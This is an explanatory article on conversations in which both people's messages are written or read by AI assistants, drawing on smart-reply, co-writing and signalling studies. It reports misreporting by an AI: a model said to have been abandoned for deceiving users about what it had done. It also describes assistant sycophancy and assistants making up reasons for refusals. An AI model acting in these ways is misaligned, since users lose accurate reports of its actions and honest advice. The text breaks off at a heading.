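# When both ends of a human conversation are handled by AI assistants

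## How a conversation comes to run through two assistants

AI-mediated communication is communication between people in which an AI system changes, adds to or writes the messages. The term covers both spelling corrections and emails written entirely by software. For years the software mostly worked at one end of the conversation, usually the sender's. By late 2026 several companies offered personal assistants that both write and read messages, so two people can now hold a conversation in which each leaves the writing and reading to their own assistant.

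The definition comes from *AI-Mediated Communication* (Hancock, Naaman and Levy, 2020), a research agenda that predates all of these products. It requires that the communication be between people and that the system act on behalf of one of them by modifying, augmenting or generating messages to achieve some goal. Asking Siri or Alexa a question doesn't count, because neither represents another person. Newsfeeds and email filters don't count either, because they support communication only indirectly. That second boundary has since become harder to draw. Unlike a filter that only moves a message to another folder, an assistant that reads the inbox and passes on a two-line summary replaces the message's words, so it seems to fit the definition even if it never sends anything.

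An assistant's principal is the person it acts for. Hancock and colleagues take the word from the economics of delegation, in which a principal gives some authority to an agent. With an assistant at each end there are two principals, and each assistant takes instructions from only one of them. Machine translation, their example of a tool that already served both sender and receiver, differs because a single system does the same job for both.

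### From suggested replies to assistants that answer alone

Hancock and colleagues sort such tools partly by autonomy, meaning how far the system can act without the sender's supervision, and partly by whether it works for the sender or the receiver. These two dimensions matter most here, and the tools have changed on both.

Auto-correct changed words the sender had already typed. Smart replies supplied the words themselves, as short suggested answers that a person could send with one tap, edit or ignore. Gmail later began completing whole sentences. Later chatbots could turn a line of instruction into a full message, which the person then read and sent. In 2020, anything more automated was still a forecast. Stanford HAI's *When AI Writes Your Email*, an article about the Hancock paper, suggested that AI systems might one day send messages with minimal involvement from the people they wrote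 for.

Two further changes brought that about. Assistants began to act without being prompted, and they gained permission to send messages. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Pulse* (2025) announced a feature that did research unprompted and delivered updates based on the user's chats, feedback and connected apps such as a calendar, but it wrote only to its own user. According to Anthropic's *Release notes* (2026), the company's Claude model could at first only search and read a Microsoft 365 account, but from July 2026 it could also draft, send and organize email if an organization's administrators enabled this.

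Together, the two allow the assistant to receive a coworker's message, work out what its user might want to say, and send the answer by itself. Ortutay (2026), in *Meta launches personal AI agent, Muse, emphasizes safety and privacy*, described this for the Associated Press as something the assistant can "theoretically" do.

Jang and Sundar (2026), in *Less Interaction But More Explanation*, distinguish AI that converses with its user, AI that filters and ranks information, and AI that helps a person write. Older tools mostly did only one of these things, while a current assistant may do all three in a single task. They argue that once an assistant also decides what to do and when, even an attentive user will struggle to tell whether it is the source of an action or merely a channel for it. They expect people who see the assistant as simply carrying out their goals to check it less, but theirs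 is a position paper, and no experiment in it tests this. The person receiving a message plausibly faces the same doubt about whether the words are the sender's or the assistant's.

### One message from Ana to Ben

Suppose Ana wants to tell her colleague Ben that she will leave their project if his report is late again. Both use assistants. Her message passes through six steps, and each can alter it.

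The conversation starts as an intention. Ana has in mind that she will leave if the report is late again. She also has much in mind that she might never spell out, including how sure she is, that she would rather stay, and that she has dropped hints before.

Next, the principal gives the assistant a brief, which covers the facts, what the principal wants and the tone to use. Ana types that Ben should know she will leave the project if the report is late again, and asks for a friendly tone. Ana herself has left out her earlier hints, and her request for friendliness conflicts with the ultimatum. If the assistant can search her mailbox, it may also add facts she did not think to mention, such as the date of the last missed deadline.

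The assistant writes a draft from this brief. In the draft, Ana hopes Ben's week is going well, says she wanted to check in on the report because timing matters to her, and closes by saying that she may need to rethink her role if delays continue. Every phrase is defensible given the brief, but one more late report might not amount to "delays continue", and the draft does not state that she will leave. The assistant also added the good wishes for Ben's week.

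When the assistant sends the message, it may choose the hour, the channel and who else gets a copy. If it copies in the project's manager, it turns a private warning into a complaint without changing the text. This step is also Ana's last chance to stop the message.

Ben's assistant then reads the message along with forty others. It has to decide what kind of message it is, and a polite note about a report looks a lot like a routine status query. It may rank the note low or merge it with other mail about the project. It may also add its own interpretation, for instance that Ana sounds stressed.

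Finally, Ben's assistant tells him that Ana checked in about the report and would like it on time. Nothing in this message is false, but it leaves out her ultimatum. This kind of shift between the position a sender meant and the one the receiver hears is called stance drift. The example is invented, and experiments would have to measure how far real assistants drift.

Ana's assistant then reports back to her that it has delivered her message, and this second report can be wrong too. OpenAI abandoned a model called GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026 partly because it regularly deceived users about what it had and had not done, according to *OpenAI Unveils Dots, a Paid Work-Focused AI Agent, at Dev Day* (2026), a news summary of reporting by the newsletter Platformer.

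If Ana had said all this to Ben in person, he might have asked whether she really meant to quit. Such a question is part of grounding, the work two speakers do to make sure they have understood each other, including repairing misunderstandings. When two assistants are in between, Ana can do this work with her assistant and Ben with his, without Ana and Ben doing any of it with each other.

Another hazard is sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with or flatter the person it is talking to at the expense of accuracy or that person's interests. Ana's assistant might assure her that her softened message is admirably firm, while Ben's might assure him that a little lateness is nothing to worry about.

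### Who approves what

How much of this Ana and Ben could catch depends on the arrangement. There are three worth separating.

When only one person uses an AI assistant, either Ana's assistant drafts the email and Ben reads it himself, or Ana writes the email herself and Ben's assistant summarizes it for him. In both cases, one of the two people writes or reads the actual words of the message.

When assistants write the messages at both ends and people approve them, Ana reads her assistant's draft before it goes out, and Ben does the same with his assistant's proposed answer. If Ana reads carefully, she has a fair chance of noticing that "will leave" has become "may need to rethink".

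When Ana and Ben both use AI assistants and neither approves messages before they are sent, Ana's assistant writes to Ben's, Ben's assistant reads the message and answers, and the two people learn afterwards what was said. Each assistant's mandate then limits what it may reveal or agree to without asking.

Approval offers limited protection because users check the messages their assistants send, but usually not the summaries of messages they receive. When Ben's assistant summarizes Ana's email, Ben doesn't already know what she meant. He can check the summary only by reading the original, which the summary is meant to save him from doing.

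Siegler (2026), a technology columnist, describes in *Blame My AI Agent* leaving an inbox to three competing assistants, each of which delivers a summary every morning. Siegler checked the inbox as well at first, but was content to stop after a few months. Siegler still turns down every reply the assistants offer to draft, wanting to know what they would tell people and what they might commit their user to. This is only one person's habit, but it suggests that people may hand over reading well before they hand over writing, perhaps because a bad reply is easier to notice than a missed message.

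How closely a person supervises an assistant can vary from message to message, even within one product. Ana could approve every email to Ben but let the same assistant answer the office caterer without checking with her.

### The assistants on offer in late 2026

Meta launched Muse for adults in the United States on 8 September 2026. Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026) calls it a proactive personal assistant, and the press-release text says it works on a person's behalf across the apps they use daily, with that person in control. Ortutay reports that it can send an email, and quotes Meta's statement that it can "negotiate on their behalf". Muse would have to negotiate with the other person in the conversation or with that person's assistant, so Meta is describing a product that does more than draft messages.

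OpenAI followed on 29 September with Dots, which it describes as always-on in *Introducing dots* (2026). A user gives a Dot a goal and sets boundaries for what it may do alone, as Fried (2026) reports in *Meet OpenAI's "dots"*. The Dot asks for approval before sensitive actions, according to Keverenge (2026) in *OpenAI's answer to Meta Muse is a cute AI agent*. A friendly note to a colleague about a report might well not count as sensitive, so a Dot could send one without asking. The Platformer journalist Casey Newton, who tested a Dot, had it decline a radio show's request that clashed with his schedule, answer a bookkeeper's questions and draft an email to a lawyer.

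Anthropic opened a research preview of Claude Duet on 21 October, with a waitlist that started with US subscribers to its Pro and Max plans. Duet sends its user a short brief each morning, watches the connected apps through the day and gets in touch when something needs attention. *Introducing Claude Duet* (2026) is not entirely clear about when Duet needs the user's approval. The opening paragraph says Duet checks with the user before it acts on their behalf, but Anthropic later praises its judgment in deciding "when to check with you first" and adds that an automatic classifier approves its actions. Read together, these passages suggest that software partly decides which arrangements need the user's approval. A second classifier checks each message for leaks of sensitive information, which is a different problem from conveying too little of what Ana meant.

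There is less evidence for Google. Siegler mentions that the company had just renamed its Gemini Spark assistant to Tasks, and found it weaker than the other three at managing an inbox. This is evidence only about reading messages. Instinct, from a start-up of the same name, is a personal assistant that people use by messaging it.

The clearest public cases of one person's assistant contacting another's also involve Instinct. In *Agent to Agent communication is coming. How will it work?*, Hylak (2026) reproduces two users' posts from that September. In one, Aaron Via reports having an Instinct ask a sister's Instinct for her Netflix code, and jokes about never having to talk to the family again. Via doesn't say whether the code arrived. In the other, Luba Yudasina told an Instinct to contact a boyfriend's Instinct about planning a surprise, then shared what his Instinct had texted him. The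 second case is fuller because it includes every step from one person's instructions, through two assistants, to a message to the other person. Both are users' own anecdotes about low-stakes requests, so they establish that assistants contact each other this way but offer little evidence of how well it works.

There is also little evidence of how often this happens. Fried reports that Muse topped the download charts in its early days, but a chart rank doesn't show how many people used it. OpenAI at first sold Dots only with its more expensive plans. On 2 December, it extended them to Plus subscribers worldwide and turned them on by default for Enterprise customers (*Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*, 2026). This wider availability doesn't show how many people let an assistant write to somebody else.

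If one person in ten delegated their messages, and users were scattered at random, only about one pair in a hundred would have an assistant at both ends. People who live or work together are more likely to both have one, because families pick up the same app and an employer can switch an assistant on for a whole office at once. Delegation at both ends will therefore probably become common between colleagues like Ana and Ben while it is still rare between strangers.

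## What suggested replies changed in human conversations

Much of the evidence on AI in two-person conversations comes from experiments with smart replies. Smart replies do far less than the assistants Ana and Ben use, since each person still reads every incoming message and decides what to send. But the experiments had real people at both ends, and in some pairs both people had the tool.

### How Google's Smart Reply picked its answers

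Google first announced automatic email replies as an April Fools' joke in 2009. Gmail Autopilot was supposed to read people's mail and answer it for them, according to The New Yorker's *Google's New Autoreply Sounds Great!!!!* (2015). In *Smart Reply*, Kannan, Kurach and colleagues (2016) describe the real product, which only offered three short answers under some emails in the Inbox by Gmail app. They had found that about a quarter of email replies were 20 tokens (words or punctuation marks) or shorter, so a ready-made answer could often be enough.

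To determine whether to suggest replies, the system first used a small neural network to estimate how likely the user was to answer the email from a phone, based on the email's words and on signals such as whether the sender was in the user's address book. This filter was meant to screen out newsletters, automatic updates, open-ended questions and sensitive topics. Only about 11% of messages passed. If the filter worked as intended, Ana's warning to Ben would have had no suggested replies. A current assistant may well treat the warning like any other email.

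For the emails that passed, a second network scored possible answers by estimating the probability of each word, given the email and the preceding words of the answer. Without restrictions, this network could have produced any sentence, including some that are common in real mail but awkward as suggestions, such as "thanks hon!" The engineers therefore limited it to a fixed set of answers. They built the set from frequent anonymized sentences, grouped these by intent (such as thanking or declining) starting from a few hand-labeled examples, and had people check the groups.

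The top-scoring answers were nearly all alike. For "Can you join tomorrow's meeting?" nine of the top ten were versions of yes, and the other was "What time?" The system marked down very general answers and then kept only the best one for each intent. Even so, refusals rarely appeared, because the network scored positive answers much higher. So the designers added a rule. If the top two answers included a yes and the top three included no refusal, the system searched again among refusals only and put the best one in third place. For the meeting question, users would see "Sure, I'll be there", "Yes, I can" and "Sorry, I won't be able to make it tomorrow".

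Kannan and colleagues believed the model had learned this lean from email, where people may say yes more often and prefer to word a no less directly. They included a refusal among the suggestions to give users a real choice. The third slot, which usually held the contrasting answer, supplied 20% of the suggestions people sent, and turning off the step that varied the suggestions cut the click rate by about 7.5%. By 2016, people were already using Smart Reply for 10% of the replies they sent from the mobile app. *Efficient Natural Language Response Suggestion for Smart Reply* (2017), a follow-up on faster scoring, describes the same trigger and the same rule about refusals.

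### An experiment with 219 pairs

Those figures show that people tapped the suggestions, but not how this affected the person on the other end. Hohenstein, Kizilcec and colleagues (2023) tested this in two randomized experiments, reported in *Artificial intelligence in communication impacts language and social relationships*.

In the first experiment, researchers recruited 219 pairs of strangers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs. Each pair had to agree by text chat on the three best changes the marketplace could make to deal with unfairly rejected work, a subject these workers had reason to care about. Each person was randomly assigned to see or not see suggestions from Google's smart reply model, so in some pairs both people had them, in some only one did, and in some neither did. Participants didn't know whether their partner had suggestions or which messages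 were sent by tapping one. The chats lasted about seven minutes and contained about 21 messages, and afterwards each person rated the other.

Smart replies made up 14.3% of the messages sent. People with access to them sent 10.2% more messages per minute. Having a partner who used smart replies did not make people send messages significantly faster.

The researchers could randomize who had suggestions but not who used them, and people who like tapping canned answers may differ from people who don't. To estimate how use affected ratings, they therefore used the random assignment as what economists call an instrument, relying only on the differences in use that the assignment caused. By this estimate, people rated partners who used more smart replies as more cooperative and felt more affiliation towards them. Ratings of dominance didn't change.

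The size of the improvement is harder to determine. The coefficients (15.66 for cooperation and 21.79 for affiliation) measure the change when a partner goes from sending no smart replies to sending only smart replies. Participants used smart replies for only about one message in seven, so ordinary use would have about a seventh of that effect, assuming the effect grows in proportion to use.

Having suggested replies barely changed how people rated their partners on cooperation and affiliation, though people who had them saw their partners as less dominant.

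The researchers also scored each message with VADER, a program that uses a text's words and a set of rules to rate how positive or negative it is. People with suggestions wrote slightly more positive messages, by 0.026 on a scale from −1 to 1, but the difference was no longer significant once the researchers removed the tapped replies. When one person used more smart replies, the other person's messages became more positive, including the ones they had typed themselves. Participants seem to have become friendlier in response to their partner's friendlier messages.

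### Why use helped and suspicion hurt

After the chat, the researchers explained what smart replies were and asked each participant how often their partner had used them. The guesses correlated only weakly with actual use (0.22). But the more people thought their partner had used smart replies, the less cooperative and more dominant they found the partner, and the less affiliation they felt. This held after the researchers accounted for how many smart replies the partner had sent.

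Using smart replies improved a person's ratings, but people suspected of using them tended to get worse ratings. Both can be true because people were so bad at telling when someone had used them. Most recipients of a smart reply probably saw a pleasant message and thought a little better of the sender.

The two findings also differ in strength. Access to smart replies was randomly assigned, so there is a good case that using them caused the better ratings. Suspicion was not assigned, and Hohenstein and colleagues call that result correlational. Suspecting a partner of using smart replies may have made people think less of them, but it is just as plausible that people with a stiff or unhelpful partner concluded afterwards that the partner was using canned answers. The result therefore doesn't establish that people punish AI use when they detect it.

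Other studies that tell people where a text came from have mixed results. *Human 2.0?*, a narrative review, finds that people who believe a message involved AI often see less effort and authenticity in it, especially when the subject is emotional. *AI outperforms humans in establishing interpersonal closeness in emotionally engaging interactions* found that text from an AI partner built more closeness than text from a human, but only when it was labeled as human-written. In two experiments with 1,141 participants altogether, *Human attribution of empathic behaviour to AI systems* (Festor, Snels and Kleinberg, 2026) found only limited evidence of a penalty for labeling relationship advice as AI-written. The smart reply result alone can't settle whether to disclose an assistant.

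### When both people had suggestions

The first experiment included pairs in which both people had smart replies, but its main estimates isolate the effect of one partner's use, adjusting for whether the other person also had access. They don't show whether the effects of two tools in one conversation add up, cancel out or reinforce each other.

The second experiment comes closer to delegation at both ends, because both people in a pair always had the same kind of suggestions or none. Hohenstein and colleagues assigned each of 291 new pairs to see Google's ordinary suggestions, only positive ones ("I can't agree more"), only negative ones ("No you are not"), or none. This time, the participants with suggestions knew that an AI supplied them.

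Pairs with negative suggestions had more negative conversations than pairs with positive or Google suggestions. The differences were modest, about a third of a standard deviation. Google's ordinary suggestions produced about the same tone as the deliberately positive set. But pairs with Google's suggestions were not significantly more positive than pairs with none, and this is the only direct comparison between pairs in which both people had the commercial tool and pairs in which neither did. A separate word count, however, found more emotional language when people had positive or Google suggestions than when they had none.

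The second experiment measured only language, not how people rated each other. The finding that smart replies make people like each other more therefore comes entirely from the first experiment and is not a measured benefit of giving the tool to both sides.

The experiments also had conflicting results on whether the friendliness spreads to what people type themselves. In the second one, the differences in tone almost disappeared when the researchers excluded the suggested replies that people had tapped. An earlier experiment by Mieczkowski and colleagues also found that smart replies leaned positive but the messages people composed did not, according to *AI Does Not Alter Perceptions of Text Messages* (2024). The spillover in the first experiment is therefore weak evidence that two assistants would push each other towards ever warmer messages.

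### Suggestions that people would not send

Individual replies can go badly wrong even when tone improves on average. For *I Can't Reply with That* (2021), Robertson, Olteanu and colleagues interviewed 15 employees of a large technology company about email suggestions, then put together 132 pairs of emails and replies based on the problems the employees described. Most of the replies were suggestions that a major email provider used in 2019, some slightly edited. The researchers varied who had sent the email and whether it had a greeting and closing, and collected 9,504 ratings from 259 crowdworkers.

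The raters judged dissonant replies the least appropriate, even less so than rude ones. One dissonant reply to the news that someone was in good health was "That's too bad." The raters also objected to replies that guessed a doctor's gender. They toned down replies that were too enthusiastic for the occasion, although only one of the 15 interviewees had brought up excessive positivity. Robertson and colleagues chose scenarios that were likely to cause trouble, so the ratings show which failures bother people but not how often those failures occur.

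The raters rewrote about 70% of the replies and were seven times more likely to add words than to remove them, often adding a thank-you or an apology. Interviewees had said that short refusals are a problem because people rarely say no without giving a reason. This is a weakness of Google's forced refusal, since a one-tap no may sound cold, whereas a one-tap yes is usually a complete answer. A user who wants to refuse has to choose between agreeing, seeming rude and typing something anyway. Robertson and colleagues say that positive suggestions could nudge people into agreeing to requests such as working over the weekend, but they did not test this.

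An assistant that writes whole messages can supply the missing explanation. If Ben's assistant declines a request for him, the refusal can be as long and tactful as he likes. But if Ben's brief doesn't include a reason for declining, the assistant may make one up.

### Suggestions that changed the writer's own view

Smart replies mostly affect how a message sounds. Longer suggestions can also affect what the writer argues, and even what the writer believes afterwards.

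In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (2023), Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues asked 1,506 people to write a short post on whether social media is good for society. A control group wrote unaided. The others saw suggestions for continuing their text from GPT-3, an early large language model. The researchers had secretly instructed the model to argue either that social media is good or that it is bad. People who saw the favorable suggestions were about twice as likely as the control group to argue that social media is good, and the critical suggestions had a similar effect in the other direction.

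Laziness explains only part of the effect. Participants wrote 63% of their sentences entirely by themselves and took only 11.5% entirely from the assistant's suggestions. The effect was larger among people who rushed, but it remained among those who spent four to six minutes on five sentences. In a survey afterwards, 45% of those who had used the assistant that favored social media said social media was good for society, compared with 35% of the control group. Few participants found the suggestions unbalanced, and even among those whose own view the assistant contradicted, only 30% did.

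The manipulation was deliberately strong, and many people hold no firm view on the subject. The survey came right after the writing, so it doesn't show how long the change lasts. But *Bias in AI Autocomplete Suggestions Leads to Attitude Shift on Societal Issues* (Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues, 2024) again found, in two preregistered experiments with 2,582 people, that attitudes moved towards the assistant's position. According to Digital Watch's *Biased AI suggestions shift societal attitudes*, warning participants about the bias did not prevent the shift, and the suggestions moved opinions more than ready-written arguments did.

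In *Reactive Writers*, Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues (2026) studied how this happens. They replayed writing sessions to 19 participants, asked what the participants had been thinking, and analyzed logs from 1,291 sessions. Writers often began judging a suggestion before they had worked out their own idea, then built on whatever it had raised. Topics in the suggestions were more likely to appear in the finished essay, even after the researchers accounted for text that writers had accepted directly. The writers still felt fully in control because they could always change the text.

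These findings may only partly apply to an assistant that writes messages on its own. Digital Watch attributes the change in attitude to people effectively writing the biased view themselves, which Ana doesn't do if her assistant writes the message. Her opinion might therefore shift less than that of someone using autocomplete, but the message could differ more from what she thinks.

### From one tap to whole messages

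Smart Reply chose its suggestions from an approved list, avoided sensitive subjects and left the decision to the user. An assistant writing from a brief has no such list. *Intersubjective Model of AI-mediated Communication* (2025) observes that writing tools that can make large changes to a message have rarely acted without the user's control. It proposes placing two AI agents between two people in a chat and letting the agents make such changes on their own.

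In the closest large test of whole messages, AI helped only the writers. *How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions* (Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 1,501 British adults wrote paragraphs about political proposals. Claude, DeepSeek or ChatGPT then wrote another version from the person's numerical rating, bullet points or full paragraph, and the person could edit it. About 10,000 other people rated the paragraphs without knowing how they were written.

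The friendly tone carried over, and writers using AI came across as friendlier (by 4.5 points out of 100), more optimistic (by 9.6), and less angry. Similarly, in *AI generates well-liked but templatic empathic responses* (2026), raters found three language models' replies to 101 people seeking support more empathic than replies by humans with a psychology background. The models' replies also followed a template. Robertson's interviewees disliked receiving messages that sounded canned, so the appeal of such replies could fade for someone who gets them regularly.

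Using AI for whole messages also changed how opinionated people seemed, which a three-word answer has little room to do. Röttger's writers seemed 7.8 points more confident with AI, and their political opinions seemed 4.5 points more extreme. An assistant can therefore make someone sound both nicer and more opinionated. The distortions were about twice as large when the model worked from bullet points as when it rewrote a finished paragraph. This is worrying for delegation, since a brief like Ana's is much closer to bullet points.

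Participants edited only 23% of the AI paragraphs, mostly lightly. In 63% of cases, they preferred the AI version to the one they had already written. In a follow-up with 669 new writers, warnings about the distortions had no reliable effect on how often people edited or which version they chose. Participants might read an email to their boss more carefully than a paragraph for a study. Still, people seem to be a weaker check when they approve a fluent draft than when they are offered three short answers and usually type something else.

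Google's designers corrected their model's bias toward positive replies by changing which candidates users saw, and clicks went up. Röttger and colleagues tried a similar method to reduce how much the AI exaggerated writers' views. They generated several paragraphs and selected the one they predicted would stay closest to the writer's own stance. This cut the exaggeration by more than half, but writers preferred the AI version in only 49% of cases, compared with 59% without the correction, probably because the selected paragraphs also made them sound less clear and confident. A company that judges its assistant by how much users like the drafts would have little reason to make this change.

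Readers also trusted people more when AI had helped them write, much as unsuspecting partners formed a better impression of people who used smart replies. Röttger's team gave 802 readers 20 pence each and let them pass some of it to a paragraph's writer, who would receive three times that amount and could return a share. Readers entrusted 1.56 pence more on average to writers of AI-assisted paragraphs. The increase was largest where the AI had most changed how the writer came across, so the extra trust went mostly to people whose paragraphs represented them least accurately. The experiment used single paragraphs on politics and nobody wrote back, so it can't show what happens over a conversation or with an assistant at the other end.

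The gain in speed seems less certain. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* covers 35 studies of AI-drafted replies to patients, most of them using simulated or de-identified messages. In the trials in working clinics, clinicians seldom used the drafts and nearly always had to edit them before sending. The drafts tended to be longer than the clinicians' own replies and did not consistently save time, although many clinicians felt less burdened. By contrast, tapping "Sure, I'll be there" takes a second because there is almost nothing to check. An assistant that sends long messages without approval could save the time spent checking them, but only by skipping the edits these clinicians found necessary.

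## Choosing which conversations to delegate and what to disclose

Ana's assistant saved her the couple of minutes it would have taken to write to Ben herself, but Ben lost the chance to judge from her own words how serious she was. Every decision to delegate a conversation involves some version of this trade-off, which is much more worthwhile for arranging a meeting than for ending a relationship.

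### What people gain by delegating

The broadest argument for delegating comes from economics. Economists use the term "transaction costs" for the effort of finding the right person to deal with, agreeing on terms and checking that everyone keeps to them. Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues, in *The Coasean Singularity*, argue that AI assistants could make these costs very low. People would use an assistant for the same reasons they hire a human agent, for instance because its time is cheaper than theirs or because it is better at the task. Even a slightly worse deal may be worth accepting if it took no effort to get.

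In *Delegating (or not) to machines*, Raveendhran, Jago and colleagues (2027; online July 2026) cite a Microsoft estimate that communication takes up 57% of employees' working hours, so delegating some of it could save time. They also asked 206 American managers about letting an AI assistant collect feedback from their staff, and 48% mentioned efficiency or convenience as a reason to do so.

Shahidi and colleagues think it may matter more that assistants would attempt things nobody bothers with now. Few people ask a dozen tradesmen for quotes to fix a sink, but an assistant could do so with almost no effort and keep trying after the first ten said no. *Coasean Bargaining at Scale* takes this idea much further. Krier, who works on policy at Google DeepMind but wrote the paper in a personal capacity, imagines assistants that know their principals would share a car to work if it added less than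 ten minutes, or would put up with loud music on a Saturday but not a Sunday. Neighbors seldom negotiate over such things because asking everyone would take more effort than the quiet is worth. An airline can't tell a life-threatening peanut allergy from a mild one, so it makes one rule for everybody. Krier thinks assistants could convey how much each passenger cares and arrange compensation.

Obadia (2026) makes a similar case in a programme thesis for the British research agency ARIA, describing assistants as people's "faithful representatives". So far these arguments are about what could happen, and they depend heavily on assistants being faithful. Krier's airline scheme would fail if every assistant exaggerated its passenger's allergy. For homeowners bargaining with a developer, Krier proposes that each privately enter the lowest sum they would accept, so that anyone who overstates it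 risks losing the deal. A conversation between two colleagues has no such rule to keep the assistants honest.

There is better evidence that AI helps people who find writing hard. Cui, Dias and Ye (2025), in *Signaling in the Age of AI*, studied the online job marketplace Freelancer.com, which in April 2023 gave some freelancers a button that writes a cover letter for the job at hand. Those whose earlier letters had been least tailored improved the most. *Labor market signals* (2026) also found that weaker applicants gained most in letter quality, but they didn't get more interviews, because the improvements were mostly in standard passages that recruiters cared little about. Older writing assistance that did not generate text may help more. Cui and colleagues cite a study in which it improved freelancers' job prospects without leaving employers any less satisfied. Such help could lead readers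 to judge people writing in a second language by their ideas rather than their grammar.

However, people enjoy some transaction costs. In slides for a talk on the Coasean chapter, Horton, Shahidi and colleagues (2025) raise a counterpoint to their own argument, Kurt Vonnegut's essay about going out to buy envelopes, in which dealing with people along the way was part of the pleasure. A phone call to a brother about who brings the salad may be enjoyable for the same reason.

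### Why it matters that the sender made an effort

In economic theory, effort is informative because a signal is convincing when it is too hard to fake. Zhu and Molnar (2025), in *Blissful (A)Ignorance*, give the example of a handwritten apology, which shows remorse better than a text message because it takes longer and is harder to fake. From that effort, the reader learns that the sender thought them worth the trouble. Once an assistant can produce the same note in a second, people who don't care can send it too, and the reader can no longer tell who cares.

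A personal message also commits its writer. If Ana types that she will leave the project, she knows Ben can hold her to it, which helps make the warning believable. If her assistant chose the words, she can later say it put things too strongly, and Ben, knowing this, may discount the warning from the start. Zhu and Molnar cite a similar argument by Wojtowicz and DeDeo that people infer what someone intends or values from observable actions, and that handing the writing to an algorithm weakens the link between what people say and what they think. This can hurt the sender as much as the receiver, since Ana's warning only works if Ben believes it.

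The best measurements of lost signals come from job applications. Galdin and Silbert (2025, *Making Talk Cheap*) studied coding jobs on Freelancer.com, where freelancers apply with a price and a short written proposal. Their data cover about 61,000 jobs and 2.7 million applications from January 2021 to July 2024, before and after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. They used a language model to grade all of the earlier proposals and about 39% of the later ones on nine questions. Five questions, which counted double, were about how well the proposal fitted the job, such as whether its writer had clearly read the post. The other four were about general qualities such as grammar and relevant experience. A proposal almost identical to another by the same freelancer got zero for fit. Click records showed how long each applicant took to apply after opening the post.

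Before ChatGPT, on jobs with budgets of $30 to $250, a proposal that scored one standard deviation higher improved a freelancer's chances as much as asking for $25.67 less. Employers paid for how well a proposal fit the job, and their willingness to pay for its general qualities was statistically indistinguishable from zero. Freelancers wrote better-fitting proposals when they spent more time, and those who spent more time were more likely to complete the job successfully if hired. The average time was only about a minute and a half, but that was apparently enough to distinguish people who had thought about the job from people who hadn't.

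By the spring of 2024, the same one-standard-deviation improvement was worth only $14.85. That figure understates the drop, because the scores had also become more spread out. The value of a single point fell from about $9.20 to $3.30, calculated by dividing the study's coefficient for the score by its coefficient for price. Higher scores also stopped predicting that a freelancer would complete the job. Among proposals written with the platform's AI tool, the ones that people spent longer on scored lower.

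This is a before-and-after comparison, and other things about the market changed over those years. To isolate the effect of the lost signal, Galdin and Silbert built a model of the market before ChatGPT and simulated what would happen if employers could learn nothing about ability from proposals. In the simulation, employers hired the most able fifth of freelancers 19% less often and the least able fifth 14% more often, though nobody has observed these shifts in real hiring. One reason for the simulated shifts is that able freelancers tend to charge more, so they lose out when employers have little to go on except price.

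Cui and colleagues come closer to observing the tool's own effect. They examined 5.8 million applications for web programming and internet marketing jobs over eight months around its launch. After the launch, the correlation between how tailored a letter was and whether the employer contacted the freelancer fell by 52%. The drop appeared within a month and also affected letters written without the tool. Employers couldn't tell which letters were which, so people who still wrote their own got less credit for it. Employers relied more on freelancers' reputation scores, which may make it harder for newcomers to get started. They found no change in the overall amount of hiring, which is compatible with the simulation because it mainly concerns who gets the work.

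The size of the loss depends on how researchers measure it. Columbia Business School reports experiments in which generative AI made evaluators 4–9% worse at telling skilled candidates from less qualified ones. Partial delegation may preserve some of the signal. Most freelancers in Cui's data sent the AI draft almost untouched, but the same person was more likely to get an offer when they spent longer editing. A one-standard-deviation increase in editing time was associated with a 0.29 percentage point increase in the offer rate, about two-thirds of the average rate for AI-assisted applications. People may edit more when a job suits them, so this doesn't prove that the editing helped.

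An employer reads dozens of cover letters from strangers, whereas Ben has worked with Ana and has other ways to judge her. He probably loses less than an employer does when an assistant writes any single message. But some personal messages, such as birthday greetings, convey little except attention, so they mean very little if an assistant sends them unprompted.

Employers can ask applicants for something that is still hard to fake. In the Tuck School of Business's *What Happens to Hiring When AI Writes Job Applications?*, Galdin suggests live conversations, live tests, or hiring someone for the first 10% of a job. Between colleagues, the equivalent is probably a phone call.

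### How people judge a message they know is AI-written

Zhu and Molnar measured how much worse people think of someone for using AI to write a message, and how rarely this happens. In November 2024, they asked 647 Americans to imagine receiving an email from someone called Alex, which was either a thank-you note from a friend, a nanny's application, a data analyst's cover letter, or feedback from a colleague. ChatGPT had written all four emails. The researchers told some participants that Alex had written every word, and others that Alex had generated the whole message with AI and changed nothing. They told a third group that either could be true, and told a fourth group nothing about how the email was written. Everyone then rated Alex on ten traits, such as sincerity and intelligence.

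Participants who knew about the AI rated Alex 1.69 standard deviations lower than those who believed Alex had written the email, a very large effect for a psychology experiment. But participants who were told nothing rated Alex about as highly as those who believed Alex was the writer (a difference of 0.07, not significant). They seem to have assumed that Alex had not used AI, even though 46% of the participants had themselves used it for a message in the previous two weeks.

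The uncertain group gives an idea of how suspicious people are once someone raises the possibility. They rated Alex 0.43 standard deviations below the human-written condition. Suppose a reader thinks there is a probability *p* that AI wrote the message, and weighs the two impressions accordingly:

uncertain rating = (1 − *p*) × human rating + *p* × AI rating

The average ratings were 0.13 for uncertain authorship, 0.39 for human and −0.94 for AI, which makes *p* about 19%. So even participants who had just read about chatbots thought Alex was about four times as likely as AI to have written the email.

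Dolan (2026) reports in *People remain “blissfully ignorant” of AI use in everyday messages* that a second experiment seven months later found the same pattern, with 654 people and new messages such as a dating profile and an apology for a canceled dinner. Participants penalized AI users because they thought the sender had made less mental effort and the text reflected the sender's feelings less accurately. People who often used AI for their own messages were no more likely to suspect it in other people's messages. This fits the smart reply experiment, in which people were poor at guessing who had used suggestions.

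The penalty applies most obviously to personal tasks. In six studies with 3,935 British participants, *Negative perceptions of outsourcing to artificial intelligence* (Claessens, Veitch and Everett, 2025) found that participants thought less of the character and authenticity of people who outsourced tasks to AI. The tasks included wedding vows, personal messages and professional work. How much the AI does also matters. Zhu and Molnar describe an experiment by Glikson and Asscher in which readers found an apology written with AI less sincere and were less willing to forgive. The effect was weaker when the sender had used AI only to translate or correct grammar. In Zhu and Molnar's own experiment, Alex did either everything or nothing, so it can't show how readers would judge Ana, who gave her assistant the facts and the main point.

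### Whether to tell people

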